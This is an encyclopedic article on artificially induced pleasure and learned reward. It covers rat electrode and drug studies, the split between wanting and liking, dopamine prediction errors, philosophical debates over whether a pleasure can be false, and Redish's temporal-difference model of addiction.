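# Artificially induced pleasure and learned reward in humans and animals

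## Pleasure, reward and the conditions they signal

Artificially induced pleasure is pleasure produced by acting directly on the brain, with an electrode, light or a drug, rather than through the senses. Most pleasure has more ordinary causes, such as food. A hungry rat licks its lips when it eats sugar, and if a tone has come before the sugar often enough, the rat will go to the feeder when it hears the tone alone. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that a rat will also press a lever for a pulse of current through a wire in its brain, although the current neither feeds it nor predicts food.

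In each of these cases, activity in the brain makes the rat learn to repeat, seek or enjoy whatever came just before or along with it. This activity is a reward signal. Sugar produces one by an inherited route, and the tone produces one by a learned route. An electric current produces an induced signal by acting on the brain without passing through the senses.

People often say that electrodes and addictive drugs "hack" the reward system. This criticism is harder to state than it looks, because a tone that signals food isn't food either, and nobody says that the tone hacks the reward system. The tone has a history of coming before food, which the electric current seems to lack. Animal experiments, patient reports and philosophical work bear on whether that history matters, and for what.

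### Primary and secondary reinforcers

Reinforcement occurs when a behaviour leads to a good outcome and the animal then does it more often. The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats solved puzzles by trial and error, made this a general law of learning more than a century ago. The term refers only to the change in behaviour, whether or not the animal felt anything.

Sugar reinforces a rat's behavior because of the rat's ancestry. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Carruthers (2023) defines primary reinforcers as things whose value natural selection has fixed, such as eating when hungry, drinking when thirsty, orgasm and, among humans, signs of being liked or admired. Secondary reinforcers, such as the tone and money, get their value from learning, because they predict or accompany primary ones.

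Punishers divide in the same way. Carruthers gives the example of someone who eats chicken salad, wakes up vomiting, and for weeks afterwards cannot bear the thought of chicken. One episode is enough to create the aversion, even if the chicken was not the cause, since a stomach virus would have the same effect. A learned association can therefore be wrong, but further experience can usually correct it. If the tone sounds repeatedly and no sugar follows, the rat stops responding to the tone.

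A reward signal's tracked state is the condition it normally indicates. For the taste of sugar, this is food entering a hungry body. Hunger is part of the tracked state because sweetness appeals less to an animal that has just eaten its fill. Carruthers argues that pleasure came to guide choice and learning because it carries information about what is biologically good for the organism. Philosophers disagree about whether a pleasant experience therefore represents something as good or is merely a command for more of itself, but both sides can accept that pleasure and benefit have usually occurred together.

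Electrical brain stimulation is neither a primary nor a secondary reinforcer. Selection cannot have fixed its value, because the rat's ancestors never encountered electrodes, and the current works without any earlier pairing with food. Drugs are harder to classify, because people smoke, drink or inject them, and the smell of the smoke or the sight of the needle can become a secondary reinforcer. So can the rat's lever once it has delivered current a few times. An induced signal soon acquires learned associations, and an experimenter who wants to study the signal alone has to separate it from them.

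### Liking and wanting

In everyday speech, people use "reward" both for enjoying something and for being drawn to it. Liking is the pleasure of a reward when it arrives. Wanting, which psychologists also call incentive salience, is the power of a reward or its cue to attract attention and prompt action. The two usually occur together, and researchers long assumed that one brain chemical, dopamine, accounted for both.

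Rats cannot report how much they like a taste, so experimenters watch their faces. Sweet tastes make human infants lick their lips and bitter tastes make them gape, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. In the standard test, the experimenter runs a solution straight into the rat's mouth and counts the licks and gapes. The rat does not have to go and get anything, so its motivation does not affect the measurement. Experimenters measure wanting by how often an animal presses a lever for a reward, how far it goes to get it, and how much it eats when food is freely available.

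Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release in several places, including the nucleus accumbens. This region deep in the front of the brain plays a large part in motivation. Opioids are a different family of chemicals that includes morphine, heroin and substances the brain makes itself. Opioids injected into certain small spots in the accumbens make a rat lick its lips more when it tastes something sweet.

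Dopamine does not appear to cause the pleasure of a sweet taste, because rats deprived of it still make the facial expressions that indicate liking. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the evidence. Drugs that block dopamine left the rats' reactions to sweetness unchanged. Berridge and his colleagues then used a neurotoxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the accumbens and a neighbouring region. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they reacted normally when a sweet solution ran into their mouths. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste, and gaped at it afterwards, so their expressions were not just a fixed reflex to sugar. Stimulating the dopamine system in rats with intact brains made them pursue and eat more food, but their faces showed no more liking for it.

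There is also human evidence. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. In a study by Fischman that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The dose was too small to produce any feeling or detectable change in the heart and circulation. The users pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said that both buttons were worthless.

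A rat's facial reactions are also behaviour, and felt pleasure has to be inferred from them. Robinson and Berridge therefore put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction. They are also defending their own theory, which not everyone in the field accepts. They single out a 2016 article by Volkow and colleagues that still ties weaker dopamine release to weaker euphoria. But studies using quite different methods have found the dissociation between wanting and liking in both rats and people. This complicates the older electrode studies, because an animal that works hard for a pulse of current shows that it wants the current, but its lever-pressing cannot establish whether it likes it.

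The anatomy of wanting and liking gives some reason to expect artificial stimulation to affect them differently. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson, who trace wanting to "large and robust neural systems" and liking to "smaller and fragile" ones. If they are right, an electrode or drug that acts broadly on reward circuits is more likely to affect wanting than liking.

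### Prediction error and blocking

A reward also teaches, and the amount it teaches depends on how surprising it is. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* defines the reward prediction error as the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it predicted. The version in common use comes from temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed for computers in the 1980s out of earlier theories of animal learning:

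δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ (delta) is the prediction error and r is the reward received now. V(now) is the value of the present situation, which is the total reward the animal expects from it, with later rewards counting for less. V(next) is the value of the situation that follows. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces V(next) because it lies further in the future. After each step, the animal adds to V(now) the error multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate.

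Suppose the tone sounds, the rat gets sugar worth 10, and the trial ends, so V(next) is 0. The learning rate is 0.1, and the tone's value starts at 0 because the rat has no expectations yet.

On the first trial the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of the tone rises by a tenth of that, from 0 to 1. On the second trial the rat expects 1, so the error is 10 − 1 = 9 and the value rises by 0.9 to 1.9. Each error is nine tenths of the one before. After twenty trials the value is about 8.8, and the same amount of sugar now produces an error of only 1.2.

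As the error at the sugar shrinks, another grows at the tone. Suppose the rat has finished learning, the tone is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. The rat can't predict when the tone will come, so it expects nothing beforehand. No sugar has arrived when the tone starts, so r is 0 and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. When the sugar comes, the error is 10 − 10 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the sugar, the error is 0 − 10 = −10. This is how the learned route works in the formula. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard view that the value of the reward transfers to the cue that predicts it.

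Many dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, review the recordings from macaque monkeys that Schultz, Dayan and Montague made famous in the 1990s. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, did not respond to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. If the reward is late, according to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the neurons fire less at the moment it was due and more when it arrives.

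Many dopamine neurons do not follow the prediction-error formula, especially those that project to regions other than the accumbens. Even in the accumbens, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, which looks more like motivation than surprise, though Dudhabhate and Costa note that a small change in how the model turns distance into value can produce the same climb. The prediction-error and wanting accounts of dopamine both have supporting evidence, and nobody has shown that one excludes the other. Neither account makes dopamine a measure of pleasure. For example, sugar that an animal fully expects produces a prediction error of zero but may still taste good.

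Blocking is the failure to learn about a new cue when an older cue already predicts the reward. Leon Kamin discovered the effect in rats, and it is the strongest reason to think that learning depends on errors and not just on things happening close together. Suppose the rat already expects the full 10 from the tone, and the experimenter now switches on a light together with the tone and delivers the usual sugar. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the 1970s theory that temporal-difference learning extends, the predictions of the two cues add up, with 10 from the tone and 0 from the light. The error is 10 − 10 = 0, and a tenth of that is still 0, so the light's prediction doesn't change. When the light later appears alone, the rat ignores it, although sugar has followed the light every time. A rat without the earlier training would have learned about the light, because its first error would have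 been 10.

Changing the reward undoes the effect. If the reward is 20 instead of 10, the error is 10 again, so the rat can learn about the light. Experimenters can apply the same logic to an induced signal by stimulating the brain when fully expected sugar arrives and checking whether the rat then learns about the light.

### Wireheading and three meanings of "hack"

Wireheading means obtaining a reward signal by acting directly on the reward system, without the state that the signal normally tracks. The word comes from science fiction and is usually credited to Larry Niven. His story "The Organleggers" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and was later retitled "Death by Ecstasy". A detective finds his old friend Owen Jennison dead in an armchair, grinning, with a cord running from the top of his head to the wall. The extract in AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* calls the device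 on his head a droud, "a current addict's transformer". Jennison has starved while the current stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) explains that he did not choose this and that somebody wanted him dead.

The word "wirehead" may be slightly newer than the story. In a message-board thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who had browsed through the story found only "current addiction", and first met "wirehead" in Niven's "The Defenseless Dead" (1973). Another contributor remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but could not supply a page. This evidence is thin. Niven may not have been the first to have the idea, either. According to a post in the same thread, Cordwainer Smith used such a device, though not the word, in a story published in April 1959.

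Present-day usage is looser. GreaterWrong gives a narrow sense, electrical stimulation, and a wider one, any method that yields "counterfeit utility" by maximising a good feeling without achieving what people value. The word "counterfeit" implies a judgment, and "hack" tends to as well. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* quotes a description of addictive drugs as inducing "a false signal of a fitness benefit" that also "bypasses higher-order information processing". Giving a false signal and bypassing this processing are separate criticisms, and people who speak of hacking often mean a third.

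Bypass occurs when a reward signal arises without its normal causes. Electrical stimulation of a rat's brain does this by definition, since it does not act through the tongue, the ears or anything the rat has learned. Bypass concerns only how the signal arises. If a device stimulated a rat's brain whenever, and only when, food reached its empty stomach, the signal would bypass the senses but still coincide perfectly with the state it tracks.

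The charge of misreport is that the signal indicates a good that is absent. This can happen without a bypass. A calorie-free sweetener acts on the rat's tongue like any other taste, but the energy that normally comes with sweetness is missing. Similarly, the tone wrongly signals food when the feeder is empty.

A signal is harmful when it works against the interests of the animal or person who has it. Real sugar can harm someone with diabetes, even though its sweetness comes through the senses and the calories it signals are present. The absence of the good that a signal normally indicates doesn't always leave anyone worse off. For example, a person trying to lose weight may use sweetener in their coffee to avoid sugar's calories. The relevant interests are the individual's own, which may differ from whatever would have left the most descendants.

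## Philosophical arguments on whether pleasure can be mistaken

A woman who has just injected heroin may feel wonderful while nothing good is happening to her. She may also know exactly what was in the syringe and have no false beliefs about what is happening, so if anything about her experience is false, it must be the pleasure itself. A belief can be false because it has content, meaning that it represents the world as being a certain way. Philosophers disagree about whether pleasures have content of this kind. Most of them built their theories around food, pain and pride, so the implications for drugs usually have to be inferred.

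### False pleasures in the *Philebus*

Plato raised the question in the *Philebus*, a late dialogue in which Socrates argues there are several kinds of false pleasure. His first example is a man who believes he is about to come into a lot of money. In *Misappearing Pleasure*, Wolfsdorf reconstructs the argument as follows. A scribe in the man's soul writes down the belief, which is false. A painter in his soul then makes a picture of him enjoying his wealth, which is false because the belief is false. The man takes pleasure in the picture, and this pleasure is false because the picture is false.

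Wolfsdorf points out that every step in this argument is questionable. A whole does not generally take on the properties of its parts. For example, a car does not regulate the flow of air and fuel into an engine just because its carburettor does. Perhaps the man's belief is false but his pleasure is only ill-founded. Even if the argument worked, it would apply to few drug highs, because it requires a false belief at the start. It would not cover the woman with the syringe, though it might cover a man who enjoys his third drink because he thinks it is making him witty.

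Socrates also argues that a pleasure can be false without starting from a false belief about the world. A hungry man feels the pain of hunger while looking forward to his dinner. The contrast makes the pleasure of anticipation seem more intense than it is, and the hunger less intense. Socrates calls only the apparent excess of pleasure false. Here the pleasure gives rise to the false belief, whereas the man dreaming of money had a false pleasure because of a false belief. Wolfsdorf compares the effect with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them.

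The comparison depends on Plato's view that pleasures and pains are perceptions of the state of the body. On this view, hunger involves both a physical depletion and the soul's perception of it, and a hungry person desires replenishment. It follows that an electrode that made a starving rat feel replenished would produce an illusion, because the rat would perceive something that was not happening. Plato's theory also implies that many pleasures nobody calls artificial are at least partly illusory. In the *Republic*, Socrates observes that calm seems pleasant when it comes next to pain. The relief of a heroin user whose withdrawal has just ended would then be partly illusory, but so would the relief of anyone whose toothache has just stopped.

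### Schroeder on pleasure and desire

In *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation*, Schroeder (2001) gave the perceptual view a modern form and acknowledged that it echoes the *Philebus*. On his theory, we perceive through pleasure how well our desires are being satisfied. In *An Unexpected Pleasure* (2006), he argues that the capacity to feel pleased is literally a sense, through which we perceive net change in the satisfaction of our intrinsic desires (desires for things we want for their own sake). The change is net because some desires may become better satisfied while others become less so.

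Suppose we could score how far a mother's desires are satisfied, and her score is 50, as she expects. She hears that her daughter has recovered from an illness, and the score rises to 70. Her pleasure represents a rise of 20, so it is accurate. On another day her score doesn't change, but she takes cocaine and feels just as pleased. Her pleasure again represents a rise of 20, though there was none. We can infer from Schroeder's theory that the high is false, with an error of 20. But if she also wants the high for its own sake, the drug satisfies one of her desires, and her pleasure is accurate to that extent.

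The theory also makes some ordinary pleasures false. Leonard Katz, reviewing Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Schroeder treats pleasure in imagination and memory as misrepresentation. Someone who enjoys remembering a holiday is not, at that moment, getting something she wanted. She makes the same kind of error as the cocaine user, though presumably a smaller one.

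Katz doubts that pleasure has this content. According to Schroeder's book, pleasure normally arises when a dopamine signal reaches the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, and pleasure takes its content from that signal. But the signal combines present rewards with predictions of later ones, and Katz adds that it also reflects novelty and uncertainty. About 14 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in response to something unpleasant, such as pain, at least while there seems to be some chance of controlling it. Katz concludes that the signal has more to do with opportunity or challenge than with getting what one wants. If he is right, a cocaine high might represent something like an opportunity to act, and would no longer be obviously false.

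Katz also criticizes Schroeder for not discussing pleasures that are fully expected, or the pleasantness of a relaxed mood. The first cup of coffee in the morning is pleasant even though the drinker knew it was coming. In his 2001 paper, Schroeder measures the change against an average over the fairly recent past, so he could reply that an expected cup may still exceed that average. But many dopamine neurons hardly respond to a fully expected reward, so dopamine could not then be what gives the coffee its pleasant content. Neither way of measuring the change accounts for the pleasantness of a lazy afternoon on which nothing has improved.

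Evidence that dopamine drives wanting more than liking is a further problem for Schroeder, since it suggests that he based his account of pleasure's content on the wrong chemical. His claim about what pleasure represents could still be true if another brain signal carried that content, but he would have to identify the signal and show that it changes with how well a person's desires are being satisfied.

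### Evaluativism

Carruthers holds that a pleasant experience represents something as good, and his version of evaluativism does not rely on dopamine. He starts from appraisal, the largely automatic process by which an animal evaluates whatever it meets or imagines. Because appraisals respond to primary and secondary reinforcers, positive valence (pleasantness) reliably accompanies things that are on balance good for survival and reproduction. Valence therefore carries information about adaptive value, as smoke does about fire.

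Smoke from a theatre machine is not itself mistaken, though people who take it as a sign of fire are. Carruthers therefore needs a reason to think that valence represents value and does not merely accompany it, as smoke accompanies fire. He finds one in how the brain uses valence. When people choose, they imagine the options, respond to each with some pleasure or displeasure, and generally choose the one that feels best. The brain also uses pleasantness in learning, when a prediction error changes the value it has stored for an outcome. Both processes benefit an animal only because pleasantness correlates with adaptive value. They would not help an animal whose pleasure correlated with the colour blue instead.

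Carruthers applies the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory of representation to valence. On this theory, a signal represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and if this fact explains how the signal's role in the animal became stable. Carruthers argues that valence represents adaptive value in this sense. Representations can be correct or incorrect, and Carruthers explicitly states that pleasures have correctness conditions in *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book.

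None of this requires a rat to have the concept of goodness. Carruthers compares valence with the sense of approximate number, which lets many animals see that one heap is bigger than another without a concept of number. The pleasure need not be conscious either. When sugar and fat reach the gut, it sends reward signals to the brain, and Carruthers counts these signals as unconscious pleasures.

Carruthers's account implies that a heroin high can be false, though he does not draw this conclusion in these works. Something seems good to the user, perhaps the warmth in her body or the room she is sitting in, and if it has no adaptive value, her pleasure misrepresents it. Carruthers comes closest to this case when he discusses moods. He accepts that a mood may have a chemical cause but argues that it is still directed at the world. A depressed person finds a blue sky or a bank of azaleas flat,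 while everything seems good to a cheerful person. By the same reasoning, a pleasure with a chemical cause can still have content, which it needs in order to misrepresent anything.

Evaluativism also implies that some ordinary pleasures are mistaken. For example, sex is pleasant even when a couple use contraception to prevent reproduction. An evaluativist could reply that the pleasure represents sex as the kind of thing that has adaptive value, which is still true. But a heroin user could likewise reply that bodily warmth and ease are the kind of thing that usually does an animal good. Carruthers notes that wine tastes better to people who expect it to taste good, so a flattering label can inflate the pleasure without an electrode in the brain.

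### Imperativism

Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me! Reflexive imperativism about affective phenomenal character*, defend a theory on which the pleasantness of an experience is never true or false. On their theory, an experience is pleasant because it carries a command to get more of that very type of experience, and unpleasant because it carries a command to get less of it. A command such as "Close the door!" can be obeyed or ignored, but it is neither true nor false. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, gives the example of a neutral sensation of warmth in the neck. To become pleasant, the sensation only has to acquire the content "Get more of me!" It does not have to represent the neck as being in a good state.

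One can also infer from imperativism that a heroin high would carry the same command as the pleasure of a good meal, and would be no more mistaken. An imperativist can still think that the user would be unwise to obey. Barlassina grants that pleasantness is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, because a bad outcome can come with a good experience. But a command can be unwise to obey without being false, so if imperativism is true, people who object to drug highs cannot do so on the grounds that the pleasure is false.

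Barlassina argues from cases in which something seems good but the experience of it is not pleasant. In one, villagers are cheering a general and a saint who have saved them from bandits. Both feel proud and see what they did as good. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint finds hers unpleasant because she believes that a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers replies that the saint makes two appraisals, because her deeds seem good to her and her pride in them seems bad. Barlassina anticipated this reply and argues that, if it were right, she would feel a mixture of pleasure and displeasure, whereas she feels no pleasure. But Barlassina invented the saint and simply stipulated that she feels no pleasure, and a real saint might well feel some.

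In *Valence*, Barlassina describes someone who bites into a hot pepper and runs to the fridge for milk, although she knows that her mouth is undamaged. Barlassina argues that the unpleasantness cannot be an evaluation of her mouth as damaged, because knowing the evaluation to be false should have stopped her. The Müller-Lyer illusion suggests otherwise, since its lines still look unequal to people who know that they are equal, and nobody concludes that vision does not represent length. Similarly, a heroin user who knows that nothing good has happened will still feel wonderful, and her knowledge does not show that the high cannot be mistaken.

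Carruthers has three main arguments against imperativism. First, he thinks imperativists must accept his own case that valence represents value, which would make the command unnecessary. (If an experience had both kinds of content, a drug high would both misrepresent value and give a command.) Second, he argues that commands should show up in the parts of the brain that plan actions or keep goals in mind, but positive valence depends mainly on the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and on the orbitofrontal cortex. Third, he notes that people stare at gruesome accidents, although an experience that commanded less of itself should make them look away.

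Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, argue that valence is a command because it carries much more information about what an animal will do than about the world. They cite a 1976 study by Mower, in which people rated how pleasant different temperatures felt. People found cold pleasant when their bodies were too warm and unpleasant when their bodies were too cool. The rating alone therefore provides almost no information about the temperature of the stimulus or the body, but pleasant and unpleasant temperatures strongly affect behaviour.

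An evaluativist can say that the pleasantness represents the value of the combination of body temperature and stimulus temperature. Martínez and Barlassina reject this because "warm body and cold stimulus, or cool body and hot stimulus" is a jumble of conditions and not a single property. This objection looks weak, since in both combinations the stimulus brings the body back towards its normal temperature, which is a simple property and an important one for a warm-blooded animal. Their argument about the brain is stronger. "More of this" is not an instruction to any muscle, and a person can feel such a command without adopting it as a goal, as when a marathon runner in pain feels the command to stop but keeps running. The location of valence in the brain therefore does little to decide between the theories.

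Imperativists also disagree about what the command is for. In *Imperative Transparency*, Martínez holds that pain is about dealing with threats to the body rather than with the pain itself. The matching view of pleasure is that eating an apple carries a command to get more of the apple. When an electrode produces the pleasure, there is no apple, so it is hard to say what the command would be for. Barlassina's self-directed command avoids this difficulty, but Kinakin (2026) objects to it in *Why representationalists can’t be desire theorists (and vice versa)*. Many philosophers who explain experience by its content also believe that when we try to attend to an experience, we find only the things it is about. Kinakin argues that if they are right, an experience cannot be about itself.

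The difference between wanting and liking also bears on this dispute. In *Loopy regulations*, Barlassina and Hayward (2019) argue that the pleasure of morning coffee motivates the drinker to have more. According to Carruthers, they count cases of motivation without enjoyment as evidence against evaluativism. Carruthers replies that appraisal separately produces an urge to act and a pleasure, and that either can occur alone. If so, an electrode might produce the urge without the pleasure. A rat in that condition would press its lever eagerly but feel no pleasure, so it would not have a false pleasure.

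### Felt quality and desire

The oldest and simplest view is that pleasure is a feeling, which we know by having it. John Locke thought of pleasure as a "simple idea" that people could learn only from experience. If pleasure is only a feeling, it has no content that could be mistaken, and a drug that produces the feeling produces pleasure in the full sense. Katz's *Pleasure* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the best-known objection. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick looked for a feeling common to all his pleasures and could not find one. Katz thinks this is not decisive, because people are poor observers of their own feelings, and examining a pleasure may itself weaken the brain activity that represents it.

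At the other extreme, some theories tie pleasure and pain to a person's wider concerns. Bennett Helm makes pain depend on a background concern for one's body, and Richard Moran makes pleasure depend on a person's skills and reasons. Katz doubts these theories because, he argues, they imply that a dying patient who had lost such concerns would not need morphine for her pain and could get no solace from it. His example supports the view that the comfort morphine gives is genuine pleasure, but it leaves open whether a genuine pleasure can also be false.

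Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, gives up the search for a feeling common to all sensory pleasures. He argues that a massage, warm sunshine and a cold beer have in common that the person wants the sensation. He refines this claim to handle two kinds of counterexample. Someone who cleans a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, but the sting is still painful, so the desire must be for the sensation for its own sake. Someone else may long for the taste of a childhood cereal, buy a box, and find it revoltingly sweet, so the desire must exist during the sensation and be for that particular sensation. His final theory is that a sensation is a sensory pleasure at time t if and only if the person having it wants that very sensation, for its own sake, at t.

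By this test, the rush from heroin is a pleasure if the user wants it for its own sake while she is having it. Its cause is irrelevant, and the pleasure has nothing to be true or false about. This verdict on drugs is again an inference from Heathwood's theory. The cereal example has a counterpart in a user who craves a dose all day and then gets no enjoyment from it. The theory implies that she has had no pleasure, however strong the craving was. Wanting a drug is therefore different from enjoying it, even though the theory defines pleasure by desire.

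Carruthers objects that we cannot desire what we already know we have, and that a person who enjoys finishing a tedious job does not want the finishing to continue. Heathwood answers the first objection with the example of a man whose dirty car is standing in the rain. Offered a garage, the man says that he wants the car right where it is. He favours something that is already so, which is the only kind of desire Heathwood's theory requires. Heathwood also accepts that, on his theory, sensations are pleasant because people want them, although most people would say that they want the sensations because they are pleasant.

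Kinakin argues that if all experience works by representing things, these theories cannot be combined to say that a high misrepresents the world and is pleasant because the user wants it. Wanting a sensation requires direct awareness of the sensation itself, but on the representational view we are directly aware only of what the sensation represents.

### False pleasures from a tone and from a drug

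A rat that has learned to enjoy a tone paired with food still enjoys it when the feeder is empty. The table lists this pleasure alongside a drug high that doesn't come from anything good. All the table's verdicts are inferred from the theories.

| Theory | What pleasure is | Drug high with no good behind it | Pleasure at the tone, feeder empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder | Perception of a net rise in desire satisfaction | False | False |
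| Carruthers | Representation of adaptive value | False | False |
| Barlassina and Khan Hayward | Command for more of the same experience | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Felt-quality view | A feeling | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Heathwood | A sensation wanted for its own sake | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |

The two verdicts agree in every row. Under Schroeder's theory, the pleasure at the tone is arguably false even when the feeder is full, because the tone sounds before any desire for food has been satisfied. The difference between induced and learned pleasures cannot be that only induced ones are ever false.

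An induced pleasure is not always false. The mother might take cocaine a minute before she hears that her daughter has recovered. Her pleasure then represents a rise in the satisfaction of her desires, and that rise has occurred. Unless the pleasure exaggerates the rise, Schroeder would have to call it accurate. But it is accurate only by coincidence, like a stopped clock that shows the right time. The time of day has no effect on the clock's hands, which suggests looking at how a pleasure is connected to the good it represents.

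One possible connection is historical, since the tone used to come before food and the current in the rat's brain never did. In Carruthers's argument, valence represents adaptive value only if carrying information about that value explains how valence's role became stable. But the electrode also sets off this type of signal, with the same history and therefore the same content. That history allows the induced signal to be false. If the test were instead the history of the cause, sugar and the tone would pass and the current would fail. Yet the tone would still pass after a week in which no food followed it, and the current would pass too if an experimenter had fed the rat after every pulse for a month.

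Present reliability better explains the case of the empty feeder. Suppose food follows the tone on 90 trials out of 100 and happens to follow the current on 5. The tone is then the better guide to food. If someone unplugs the feeder, the tone's reliability drops to 0 and it becomes the worse guide. The imaginary device that stimulates the brain only when food arrives in the stomach would be 100% reliable. Reliability is therefore a good reason to trust one signal over another, but it does not distinguish learned signals from induced ones.

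A more promising difference is in what could reveal the error. When sugar fails to follow the tone, its absence is evidence that the tone was misleading. It is less clear what evidence could show that pleasure from a drug is mistaken. On Carruthers's account, the brain revises its stored values by comparing the pleasure it gets with the pleasure it expected. If a drug produces the pleasure directly, the brain is checking its expectations against a value that is itself wrong.

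This difference does not depend on evaluativism. Martínez and Barlassina describe the same kind of learning in terms of commands, where a command's stored strength rises or falls according to the strength of the command in a new experience. An imperativist who denies that a high can be false can still accept that it corrupts the standard the brain uses to learn.

The correction has to come from a pleasure's consequences, because beliefs do not change the feeling. Knowing that a pepper is harmless does not stop it from burning, just as knowing that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal does not make them look equal. Some drug pleasures can be corrected by their consequences. A night of vomiting can put a person off tequila as easily as off chicken salad. Some natural pleasures are fairly hard to correct in this way. Years of tooth decay, for example, do not usually spoil the taste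 of sugar. Nausea is unpleasant and follows the drink within hours, so the brain can connect the two. Slow damage to the liver may cause no unpleasant feeling until long after the pleasure that led to it.

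## Computer models of learning from an induced signal

If a drug corrupts the standard the brain uses to learn, an animal that takes it should keep making a mistake that experience would normally correct. Computer models make this idea precise enough to test. Most of them represent the animal as an agent, a program that chooses actions, receives rewards and updates a stored value for each situation.

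### How a false prediction corrects itself

Suppose a rat has learned to expect sugar worth 10 after a tone, and the experimenter then unplugs the feeder. On the first trial without sugar, the error is −10, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the tone's value falls by 1, to 9. On the next trial the error is −9, so the value falls to 8.1. After twenty trials without sugar, the tone's value is about 1.2.

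Larger errors produce larger corrections. If the rat valued a tone at 100, that value would fall by 10 on the first trial without sugar. If the feeder instead starts to deliver sugar worth only 6 after a tone valued at 10, the first error is −4, and the tone's value gradually falls to 6.

The formula gets the direction of the correction right but leaves out part of how animals learn that a reward has stopped. The neuroscientist A. David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), points out that the firing of dopamine neurons slows much less when a reward fails to come than it speeds up when one arrives unexpectedly. A response that an animal has given up can also come back later, which would be hard to explain if the old value had simply disappeared.

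### Redish's model

In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the error disappears once the agent expects exactly what it gets. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whatever the rat expected. If dopamine carries the prediction error, Redish reasoned, every dose should produce a positive error, however well the rat has predicted it. He replaced the usual formula with this one:

δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

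R is the reward on reaching the next state, d is how long the agent waited for it, and D is the surge of dopamine from the drug. "Max" means the larger of the two quantities in the braces, so δ can never fall below D.

Contrary to what Redish states, the printed formula does not reduce to the ordinary one when D is 0. It gives the larger of the error and 0, which can never be negative, so a rat with an unplugged feeder would never lower its expectations. He evidently meant this lower limit to apply only when the agent takes the drug.

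Suppose food and a drug each bring a reward of 10, the trial then ends, and there is no discounting. The learning rate is 0.1 and the drug's D is 2. The food's value approaches 10 and stays there, as the tone's did when it predicted sugar.

For the drug, the first error is 10 − 0 + 2 = 12, which adds 1.2 to the value. After 17 trials the value is just under 10, and the next trial takes it to 10.2. From then on the first quantity in the braces is less than 2, so the error is exactly 2 and the value rises by 0.2 every trial. It reaches about 26.6 after 100 trials and 207 after 1,000, while the value of the food stays at 10.

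The drug's value rises without limit because of the floor. Without it, the extra dopamine would only make the error 12 − V(now), and the drug's value would settle at 12, as if the drug were a slightly better food. In this model, drugs therefore differ from ordinary rewards because of one assumption, that expectation can cancel R but cannot reduce D.

A cue for the drug can still lose its value. If salt water replaces the cocaine after the hundredth trial, D is 0, the error is −26.6, and the cue's value starts to fall as usual. But as long as the rat keeps getting the drug, it cannot learn that a value of 26.6 is too high for a reward of 10.

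Redish explicitly says that δ is not pleasure, and he compares the stored value to wanting rather than liking. The value that a rat in his model places on the drug could keep rising even as the rat's enjoyment of it declined.

In Redish's own simulations, R was 1 and D only 0.025. The agent took the drug at first because of R, and the effect of D built up slowly. Given a choice between the drug and another reward, it chose the drug more often after 750 to 1,000 actions than after 250 to 500, though it could still choose the other reward if that was large enough. When Redish put a price on each reward, the agent cut back on both, but only about half as steeply on the drug. This agrees with evidence that drug users respond to price, though less than people do for most other things.

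Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without limit, so he ran a version in which the effect of dopamine shrank by 1 per cent with every dose. The agent behaved in much the same way, but the drug's value stayed finite and, in the example above, would never reach 30.

### Tests with cocaine and nicotine

Blocking can be used to test for the extra error. If a tone already fully predicts food, the error is 0, so a light added to the tone gains nothing. If the tone predicts a drug instead, the error is still 2, and the light gains 0.2 on every trial. Redish predicted that cocaine and other drugs of abuse would not show blocking.

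A rat with no earlier training with the tone starts with an error of 12, so the light gains 1.2 on its first trial, six times as much as in a rat trained with the tone beforehand. With these numbers, the model implies that blocking is weaker but still present. An experimenter has to check both whether the second cue gained any value and whether it gained less than in a control group.

In 2007, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler published a test using rats that gave themselves cocaine. *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) says the test measured what the rats had learned by how well a cue revived their drug seeking. The rats showed blocking, as they would with food.

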